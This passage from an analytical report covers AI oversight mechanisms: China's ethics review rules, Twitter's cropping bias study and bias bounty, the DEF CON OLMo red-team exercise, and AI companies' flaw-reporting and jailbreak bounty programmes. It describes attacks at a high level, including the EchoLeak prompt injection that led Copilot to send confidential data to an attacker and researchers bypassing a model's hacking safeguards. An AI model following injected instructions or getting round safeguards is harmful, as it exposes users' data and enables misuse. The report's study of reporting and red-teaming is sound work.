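SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis for European standards bodies, compares this list with the high-risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. The Chinese categories are broader and serve only to trigger a closer review.

Once the committee has given preliminary approval, the organisation applies for re-examination. Private companies apply to their provincial authority, while large enterprises owned by the central government apply to the ministry responsible. Under the 2023 measures, the authority convenes at least five respected specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee may take part, and every expert must declare any direct interest.

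The panel examines whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. It must consider the state of China's scientific development, which allows it to weigh technological progress against ethical risk. The panel can only approve or disapprove, and at least two-thirds of all its members must support the result. The organisation should receive an answer within 30 days.

The committee then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. The panel has a veto, because the 2023 measures make it a violation to carry out listed work that has not passed both stages. After approval, the committee normally has to check listed projects at least every six months.

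One large exemption lets a project skip re-examination if another regulator already requires registration, filing or approval and checks ethics as part of that process. The measures name three such areas: recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes. 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's official explanation of the measures, justifies the exemption as relief for companies. Exempt projects still need the committee's own review.

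### How a news model would go through the procedure

Suppose a private company is developing a model that will choose, summarise and recommend news stories to millions of people. The project leader sees that the model could affect public order and applies to the company's ethics committee, which accepts the application on 1 September.

Five of the seven members meet. They might ask whether the training data favours some regions or groups, whether readers will know why they see a story, whether editors can override the model, and whether its logs would be enough to trace how a false report spread. They must also decide whether the model is on the high-risk list, which it plainly is because it can influence public opinion. Four members vote for preliminary approval. The committee must finish by 1 October unless it extends the deadline.

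The company applies to the provincial authority, which receives the papers on 5 October and convenes a panel. The panel should answer by 4 November. If it disapproves, the company cannot go ahead. If it approves and the committee gives final approval on 6 November, the company must register the project in a national system by 6 December. The company must also send the government its annual reports on the committee and the project by 31 March, and the first follow-up review is due by early May.

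The October stage might not apply at all. A news service of this kind may already have to file its algorithm with another regulator, and if that regulator checks ethics, the company does not have to apply to a panel. The exemption could therefore remove many of the most influential models from expert re-examination, though not from government scrutiny.

### The 2026 pilot and the first signs of practice

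On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot program for AI ethics review and services in the provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. The ministry cited algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). OpenAI's advisory council had raised the concern about emotional dependence in January.

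SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes the pilot, which ran from 1 June to 30 November in one or two cities in each province. The cities were to set up committees and service centres, build a database of risk cases and help write more than five technical standards. Each province had to hold at least three expert re-examinations. The ministry monitored progress every month and promised publicity, favourable policies and funding to the regions that did best.

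Three re-examinations in six months is a small number for a province with a large AI industry, but they would at least show whether panels can meet the 30-day limit. The rewards are a weaker test, because a city could earn them by setting up many committees and completing many reviews even if its reviewers had never refused a project.

There is little public evidence of results. At a press conference on 26 August, vice-minister Xin Guobin said that the ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities. 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) does not include the number of committees, refusals or penalties. The pilot has ended and the cities must send the ministry summary reports, which may include some of these figures.

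Some companies and developers have responded to the new demand for review. The social app Soul set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). In July, developers released a new version of Yijian, an AI system that assists ethics reviewers. It now handles AI projects as well as basic research, with a focus on medicine, according to 每经网's *伦理审查智能体系统“一鉴”2.0发布* (2026). Such a tool may help an inexperienced committee find gaps in an application, but it cannot make the members independent of their employer.

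Inexperience is a problem even in medicine, where ethics committees are well established. Liu Junrong, who directs a research institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the ability of ethics committees at Chinese medical institutions varies widely. Liu wanted committees to bring in independent advisers where their members lack expertise. Inexperience will probably be a bigger problem at AI companies, many of which are setting up committees for the first time.

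### Company reviewers and government control

The Chinese rules address several weaknesses of voluntary boards. Google could dissolve its council after nine days, and Axon could announce a product without consulting its board. A Chinese company whose project falls within the measures needs approval from reviewers, and it cannot lawfully avoid review by closing its committee. Deadlines limit how long the review can take. Registration gives the government the members' names, and anyone may complain to the company or the authorities about a breach. Under the 2023 measures, committee members can also be penalised for favouritism or neglect of duty, which gives them a personal reason to take the work seriously.

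But the company still chooses the people who review it, and one or two outsiders on a committee of seven cannot outvote the employees. The company also controls which projects reach the experts. Its project leader first judges whether a project needs review, and its committee then judges whether the project is on the high-risk list. If either is wrong, the government may never convene an expert panel. Microsoft's reviews depend on a similar first judgment by the product team. China's measures go further and make companies primarily responsible for investigating their own violations, although higher authorities take over when the organisation itself or its managers are suspects.

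Penalties are uncertain too. The AI measures contain none of their own and refer to other laws. The draft named only the law on scientific and technological progress, while the final version adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. This gives regulators more laws to apply when a project has also mishandled data. The penalty for a company whose only offence is skipping a review is less clear.

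Another objection concerns the system's purpose. In the introduction to its translation of the draft by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the reviews as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". None of the six criteria mentions the Party. The political element lies in the references to public order and the high-risk category for systems that influence opinion.

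A model that could manipulate millions of readers is worth examining in any country, but in China the same category could cover a tool that helps people organise a protest, and the government convenes the experts who decide. The arrangement is also poorly suited to handling objections when the state is the customer. Microsoft restricted the Israeli military's use of its cloud after journalists and employees protested publicly, but a Chinese committee that objected to a police surveillance system would have to persuade experts convened by the same government that wanted it.

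Outsiders have little chance to judge how the committees handle such conflicts. The 2023 measures call for review procedures to be public, but neither set of rules requires committees to publish their decisions. Their annual reports go to a government platform, and members may not disclose technical secrets or other unpublished information without permission. Axon's board, by contrast, could speak freely once a product was public.

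## Twitter and DEF CON: paying outsiders to report bias and other flaws

Users often notice flaws that a company's own reviewers missed, but a channel built for security reports may not cover complaints that a product treats one group of people worse than another. In 2021 the social network Twitter, now X, tried paying outsiders to report such bias. In 2024 the maker of a language model paid hackers to find behaviour that contradicted its documentation.

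### The complaints about cropped photos

Twitter automatically cropped large photos to fit users' timelines. In September 2020, users began posting examples in which the preview showed a white face and cut out a Black one. The preview of a Zoom call picture showed a white man and cut out his Black colleague. The preview of an image combining photos of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell showed McConnell, according to WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern*.

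Since 2018 Twitter had cropped photo previews using a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. Its developers had trained it on recordings of eye movements. The model scored points across the photo, and the software cropped around the point with the highest score. If two faces scored almost equally, the software still cropped around the slightly higher one, and everyone who saw the preview saw only that face.

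Twitter replied that its tests so far had shown no racial or gender bias. It had compared each pair of demographic groups 200 times, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. It admitted it should have anticipated the possible harm when it designed the feature, and promised a more rigorous analysis.

### Twitter's own study

Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, published that analysis in May 2021 as *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They used photos of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they put a random photo from one group beside a random photo from the other and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. Without bias, each group's photo would contain that point about half the time.

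Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives its main results as percentage-point differences from an even split. The algorithm favoured white people over Black people by 4 points overall, 7 among women and 2 among men. It also favoured women over men by 8 points, although some users had complained of the opposite. The gap was widest between white women and Black men, where the algorithm chose the white woman 63.5% of the time. The margin of error was about one point.

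The users were therefore right about race, but the size of the effect depended on the photos. Yee and colleagues suspected that the algorithm responded to contrast, since many of the celebrities were photographed against dark backgrounds that made light skin stand out. When they scored each photo separately, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. One Twitter user had independently tested 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, and the algorithm chose the Black face more often.

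The choice of photos mattered even more for another complaint, that the software cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each gender and found at most three crops per gender that missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, instead used 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, with company logos behind them. Twitter's algorithm cropped 138 of these, or 41%, to the body, often because it had focused on a logo or an accessory. Google's and Apple's algorithms nearly always kept the face. The researchers deliberately chose difficult photos, so the 41% rate does not apply to ordinary ones. But women photographed at such events had a real problem that Twitter's random sample was too broad to detect.

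Yee and colleagues recommended removing the cropping algorithm rather than adjusting it until it favored every group equally often, because even a perfectly balanced algorithm would leave users no say in how they appeared. Twitter agreed that cropping "is a decision best made by people". In May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions in full on its mobile apps, with a preview for the person posting. Users had brought about this change by complaining publicly, without a formal reporting channel.

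### The bias bounty of 2021

Public complaints don't reliably reveal bias, because companies tend to respond to the loudest people. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, told Platformer in *How Twitter got research right* that affected groups often have no contacts at a platform. Some harms are also spread so thinly that individual users may not notice them. Chowdhury had trained as an ethical hacker and borrowed the idea of a bounty from security.

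The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and was open to anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Entrants received the saliency model and the code that turned its scores into crops. They had to find a harm that Twitter's own study had not covered, explain why it mattered, and submit code that let the judges reproduce it. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) warned that the company's ordinary security bounty would close any bias report as "Not Applicable", so the contest was the only place to submit one for money.

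Chowdhury's team found the scoring rubric the hardest part to design, because it had to compare very different harms. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that an entry earned base points for each type of harm. Stereotyping, denigrating or under-representing a group earned more than damaging someone's reputation or finances. Harms that arose from natural photos earned more than those that required someone to doctor an image. The judges then applied multipliers for factors such as severity of the damage, number of users affected, likelihood of the harm and clarity of the evidence.

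One entrant, the Cambridge computer scientist Verő, published her own scoring. *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive* tested the algorithm on photos of homes and possessions from families with different incomes. The algorithm tended to choose poorer families' rooms, perhaps because they were more cluttered, but richer families' objects, which were often shinier or had logos. Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for reputational harm, a total of 63. Her multipliers were 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for affected users, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. She multiplied 63 by the sum of these, 6.3, for a score of 396.9.

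The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harm from AI, objected that extra points for the number of people affected discourage entrants from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. The penalty would be modest by Verő's arithmetic, since her score would have fallen by about 5%, to 378, if her multiplier for affected users had been 1.0 instead of 1.3. But Twitter never published the winners' scores, so outsiders can't check how the judges used the rubric.

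The winner was Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, according to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*. He compared the scores of altered faces and showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the other winning entries:

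| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | Preference for faces that fit stereotypes of beauty |
| Second | $1,000 | People with white hair rarely chosen in group photos |
| Third | $500 | English text preferred to Arabic in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | Emojis with lighter skin preferred |
| Most generalizable | $1,000 | Padding around a photo prevents the cropping |

The bounty uncovered biases related to age, disability and language, which Twitter's study of race and gender could not have found. It did less for Twitter's users, because the company was already abandoning the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but called the algorithm unimportant compared with the ones that order the timeline or choose advertisements. It also pointed out that the prizes averaged only $1,400, and the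 people who first complained in 2020 received nothing.

Twitter planned to use the rubric in its own risk assessments, but the team behind it did not last long. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half its 7,500 employees in early November. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022), in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs as critics see a ‘lack of care’*, reported that staff said the teams he had eliminated included one that checked the algorithms for bias. Gizmodo found tweets from around half a dozen affected members of Chowdhury's team, and Chowdhury posted a screenshot showing she was locked out of her work email. The company has held no public bias bounty since.

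### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

In August 2024, DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted an exercise with a much wider scope. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days testing OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. OLMo ran alongside a second model, WildGuard, which was supposed to catch harmful requests and answers.

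Participants had to show that the system did something its documentation ruled out, or failed to do something the documentation promised. The organisers made this easier by deliberately writing claims that OLMo could not meet, including that it supported all common uses of a language model. Judging reports against the documentation let one channel accept reports about security, bias, false information or anything else the documentation covered.

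Participants filed 200 reports. The judges, from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, asked whether each problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

Each report made a scientific argument that needed its own review, so the judges began with quick checks and sent most reports back after them. The most common reason was that a participant had produced one example of a known weakness without showing a systematic flaw. To keep people engaged, the judges introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts and reserved $500 for evidence of a general failure. But participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, and the $50 payments brought in so many that the judges stopped accepting single jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

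The demand for more evidence and the later rule against single jailbreaks frustrated one security engineer. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend keeping small rewards but limiting how many each person can collect. They also suggest tracking reporters' past accuracy, since some participants made claims that their own data contradicted.

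The reports had some practical effect. While reviewing them, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo too loosely, so that when WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse but did not block the answer. Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to protect responsible users, but the model could still give the same bad advice to anyone who had not read the documentation. A company that judges flaws against its own promises can always stop a flaw from counting by promising less, without changing the model.

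### Why one bad answer proves little

The DEF CON judges demanded systematic evidence, which frustrated participants used to security work. To report a vulnerability in a PDF reader, a researcher needs only one file that reliably triggers it. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and even a fair model will sometimes favour one group over another by chance. A report of bias therefore has to show how often the model favours one group.

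Suppose a tester suspects that a chatbot favours men when choosing between job applicants. The tester writes pairs of equally strong applications, randomly gives one in each pair a man's name and the other a woman's, and shuffles their order. A single pair can't show bias, because a fair chatbot would pick the man half the time. If the chatbot picks the man in seven pairs out of ten, the evidence is still weak, because a fair chatbot would pick at least that many men about 17% of the time. If it picks the man in 70 pairs out of 100, the evidence is much stronger, because a fair chatbot would pick at least that many only about once in 25,000 such tests. The tester can then report a rate of 70%, plus or minus nine percentage points.

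Detecting smaller biases requires many more comparisons. When the true rate is near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Twitter's first test, with 200 comparisons per pair of groups, had a margin of about seven points. It would probably have missed the 2-point preference for white men over Black men, and had only about an even chance of detecting the 7-point preference among women. The later study's 10,000 comparisons reduced the margin to one point.

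Repeating a test is not enough if the tester reports only the most striking results. Someone who tests a perfectly fair model for 20 kinds of bias, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get one false alarm on average. The DEF CON software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the tests that found nothing.

This standard of proof protects companies from false reports, but it excludes many of the people who experience bias. A user whose face disappears from a preview can't be expected to run 10,000 comparisons. Even Verő, who could write the code, had time to test only 31 of the 1,046 categories in her collection of photos before Twitter's deadline. Kucenko and colleagues want bounties to require less technical skill. A company could accept a plausible example from a user and run the larger test itself, as Twitter eventually did with users' complaints in 2020.

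### Who pays for reports of bias now

Few organisations have followed Twitter's example. Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programmes, including Twitter's. All were temporary contests run by American organisations. Published prize funds ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter was the only company among them to invite the public to find bias in its own product.

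The US Department of Defense provided the largest fund, which in early 2024 paid people to find bias in an open-source chatbot. Entrants wrote prompts based on realistic military tasks, such as choosing people for officer training. The first 35 to submit five valid findings could compete for the main prizes. The winner, who blogs as securingdev, writes in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* that the judges had no established way to classify bias and rejected some early findings because the chatbot had used words like "might" or "likely". The winner got better results by changing one detail of a prompt at a time and recording repeated tests. The department promised a second contest, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024).

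Bugcrowd, the bounty company that helped run the contest, now sells bias assessments to other organisations. These are private, so only researchers Bugcrowd has approved can take part, and the public may never learn who the customers are or what the researchers found.

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury led until 2025, runs the main public programme. In 2024 it announced the first of ten planned bounties, with $10,000 in prizes and support from Google's charitable arm. Its contests have given entrants datasets to analyse, not access to a company's product. In the first, entrants built models to predict whether a prompt would lead a chatbot to give a biased or misleading answer. Such contests may improve methods for detecting bias, but they don't give users a way to report a biased product to the company that can fix it.

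Humane Intelligence held its most recent contest in October and November 2025. Its *Programs and services* announced a move in 2026 to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries, to cut costs and reach people without advanced degrees. A foundation is paying for the move, but Humane Intelligence is still raising money for future bounties.

Some AI companies accept reports of harmful output but don't pay for reports of bias. X still runs a security bounty, but its policy in June 2026 excluded problems with AI models and gave an email address for reporting them.

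## AI companies' reporting policies: what they accept and refuse

Hardly any AI companies pay for reports of bias, but most have some way to receive reports of other flaws. Piao and colleagues looked for reporting policies at 264 companies that sell AI products and compared what the policies covered. The companies were far more willing to accept reports about stolen data than about harmful or false answers, although many publicly known incidents involve such answers.

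### Who has a policy

The sample came from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. It ranged from makers of large language models to companies selling data analysis tools. For each company, the researchers looked for a security.txt file, a standard file where websites list their security contact. They also searched the main bounty platforms, the web and the company's own site.

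The researchers found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 8% offered only a contact address, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 40% ran a bug bounty. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but someone with a flaw to report would probably have had as much trouble finding them.

Only 8% of companies that make AI models lacked a reporting channel, the lowest share of any group, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find the platforms harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot, so their makers may feel less need for reports.

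Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of those policies, 67% offered researchers some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other 120 policies. Policies that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to include a response time. Companies with experienced security teams tend to write fuller policies and are also more likely to have thought about AI, so mentioning AI probably doesn't itself make a policy better.

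Most of the remaining companies had policies that neither invited nor excluded reports of AI flaws. Some of them accept such reports anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run commands, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. But a researcher can't know in advance whether a company will accept a report, and may not want to spend a week on one that the company could reject as out of scope.

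Seven companies refused AI reports outright. The earliest policy change the study found was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor explicitly excluded AI.

### Which flaws are in scope

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies listed each kind of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The table shows some of their counts. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers, data poisoning means corrupting the material a model learns from, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

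| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, companies clearly tend to accept a flaw when it breaks a familiar security rule, such as that one customer must not see another's data. Whether the attacker used a traditional technique or tricked a language model makes little difference to them. They are also keen to hear about model extraction, which threatens their own property. They are least interested in flaws that consist only of the model's output.

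Companies that accept reports of AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for most other flaws. Of 33 bounty programs that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most other flaws, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents up to 2024 that involved companies in their sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, researchers and users. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. Model theft and inputs crafted to confuse a model, which several large companies' policies covered in detail, each accounted for few incidents.

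The comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults someone than a vulnerability that a company quietly fixes. A successful security channel also prevents incidents, so a low number does not mean the channel is unnecessary. Still, the figures suggest that many people experience harms that few companies have invited them to report. OpenAI was the company most often linked to misinformation incidents, and its policy at the time put such problems "strictly out of scope".

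### An open database and a leaking assistant

Two cases from 2025 show that what happens to a report can depend on whether the company has a channel for it and whether the flaw fits the categories that channel accepts. In January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems.

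The researchers were unsure whom to tell, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Somebody closed the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek had not replied to the researchers when the news became public.

The report to DeepSeek concerned an ordinary mistake in setting up a database, not the model's behavior, so no security team would have called it out of scope. A monitored address for security reports would have cost DeepSeek almost nothing. Without one, the company was lucky that the finders were professionals willing to guess where to send the report.

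The other case, EchoLeak, was a flaw in the AI itself. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything.

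Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft's security response centre in January 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and published it that June under a CVE number. It said no customer was affected. The process took months, but Microsoft would have used the same one for a conventional vulnerability.

EchoLeak fitted this process because it let an attacker steal data. Shane Jones had a much harder time with his complaints about Copilot Designer's output.

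### Testing the reasons for refusal

Seven companies told researchers that they exclude certain AI flaws because the behaviour is to be expected. The travel company Skyscanner called some problems "acceptable behavior from LLM models", and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* described abuse risks as "often inherent to product features".

This is partly reasonable, because every language model makes false statements and its maker learns little from one more example. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spellchecker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. But AI companies, unlike the makers of spellcheckers, publish rules about what their models will refuse, and an answer that breaks those rules is a flaw even if the company expected it. A company can reasonably turn away single examples of a known weakness, but it has less excuse for turning away evidence that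 the weakness is more common or more dangerous than it thought.

Another five companies, including Meta, excluded flaws that researchers could not reliably reproduce. Companies do need some protection against flukes. In OpenAI's bounty for safety problems, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), an attack that plants text to hijack another person's AI agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify.

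A threshold is better than a blanket exclusion because researchers know what they have to prove. But 50% is a high bar for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat, because the expected number of successes matters more than the success rate. If an attack works one time in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1,000 people's agents read the planted text, the attacker can expect to hijack about 100 of them.

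OpenAI was also one of two companies to argue that some flaws have no fix. It said problems with a model's behaviour "cannot be fixed directly", since there may be no faulty line of code to change. A case in June 2026 tested this argument. On 9 June, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed them and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one.

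When the US government learned of the Amazon report, it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took the model offline for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

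Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had not been very dangerous, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The argument that there is no fix therefore holds for jailbreaks in general, but a company can often block a particular one if it knows about it and is willing to block some harmless requests too. Even without a fix, a report could help the company watch for misuse.

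Google excluded jailbreaks for a different reason, saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections such as EchoLeak, where the attacker and the victim are different people. If someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, nobody else needs protecting. The reasoning fails when the user can use the answer to hurt other people, as with instructions for making a weapon. It also ignores harm to the user. Dangerous medical advice can harm a person within their own session, even if they never tried to jailbreak the chatbot.

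The most common reason, which eight companies gave, was that the flaw had no demonstrable impact. Google (2023) applied a version of this test when it excluded harmful uses of its AI that were already possible with other tools. The test is fair for jailbreaks, and companies have begun to develop ways to apply it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that grades jailbreaks used for hacking from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it.

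A jailbreak scores 0 if it adds nothing to the attacker's abilities, regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

With such a scale, a company doesn't have to treat all jailbreaks as harmless or all of them as emergencies. But the draft covers only hacking, so it doesn't help with reports of bias or of a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The company that made the model also still grades the jailbreaks. After a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only public information, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.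 Anthropic may well be right, but an outsider would struggle to check its conclusions.

The number of reports also gives companies a practical reason to keep the scope narrow. Prompt injection findings on HackerOne rose by 540% in a year, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. AI has since made it easy to produce convincing reports that may be wrong. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of such reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which several organisations support, paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

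If a company paid for every harmful answer, it would have far more reports to read, since users can generate such answers endlessly. The judges at DEF CON had this problem with their $50 payments. This is a good reason not to pay for each example, but a company can still accept reports without paying for them or investigating each one. Piao and colleagues recommend something close to this: companies should set up a dedicated way to report harmful content, track the trends, and share the data with outside researchers, though bounties need not cover such content.

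### The programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

All three companies separate conventional security from problems with their models' behaviour, though they draw the line in different places. These are their main programmes for AI flaws:

| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks that reveal information on biological threats | $35,000 |
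| OpenAI, safety | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, abuse of accounts | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards | $50,000 |
| Google, AI | The public | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | $20,000 |

Anthropic separates security flaws from problems with model behavior more sharply than the other companies do. Its security bounty policy of May 2026 covers its code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report to a separate email address. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three working days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules, although it alone decides whether they acted in good faith. It is unclear whether these promises also apply to someone who reports a jailbreak to the other address.

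Anthropic runs a private programme that pays for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Accepted applicants receive free access to its latest model and a set of test questions about biology. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

The programme grew out of temporary contests. In the first, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for breaking unreleased safeguards. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. Anthropic later ran a similar test of an updated version. These contests let outsiders attack a safeguard before the public depended on it, which a reporting channel for released products can't do.

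Since July 2026, Anthropic has also had a HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks that could help with hacking, and it has promised a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It took these steps after the Fable 5 shutdown, when a single report led to its newest model being offline for more than two weeks.

OpenAI has changed its approach more than the other two. The policy that Piao and colleagues read directed complaints about a model's behaviour to a separate channel that paid nothing. OpenAI's March 2026 public safety bounty pays for some of these flaws, including cases where an agent takes harmful actions. Staff can pass a report between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one may not have to start again.

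OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The old objection that some flaws have no fix applies here too. A tendency to encourage emotional dependence, for example, could do great harm, but OpenAI might have to retrain the model to reduce it.

OpenAI also offers much larger rewards for security flaws than for safety flaws. Quinn reported in DIGIT that a safety flaw could earn at most $7,500, while a security flaw could earn up to $100,000. By November, bonuses had raised the security maximum to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The gap may partly reflect OpenAI's priorities, but a bounty also has to compete with what criminals would pay, and they will pay a lot for a way into a company's systems.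 Whatever the cause, a researcher who needs the income has little reason to look for safety flaws.

Biology is the exception. In July 2026, OpenAI made a temporary bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Like Anthropic's programme, it is open only to approved applicants.

Google launched its separate AI programme in October 2025, with a single reward table for security flaws and abuse. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and what Google calls alignment issues, though Google encourages people to report these through other routes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products, or about 2.5% of the $17.1 million it paid for flaws of all kinds in 2025 alone.

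None of these programmes is designed to pay for evidence of bias, false information or harm to users' mental health. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, would like companies to use the methods of security reporting for a much wider range of AI flaws. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, argue that outside testers bring diverse views and catch problems that a company's staff miss. HackerOne would profit from the extra work, but the results of Twitter's bias bounty support the argument.

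### Who may talk about a jailbreak

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their biology programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. They have a strong reason to do so, because publishing a working jailbreak could help people get information about biological weapons. But Anthropic's agreement also bars participants from discussing, without permission, jailbreaks the company has already fixed, the details of its safeguards or the models they tested. They may say little more than that the programme exists and that they took part. The public therefore has to rely mostly on Anthropic to learn how well its safeguards withstood testing.

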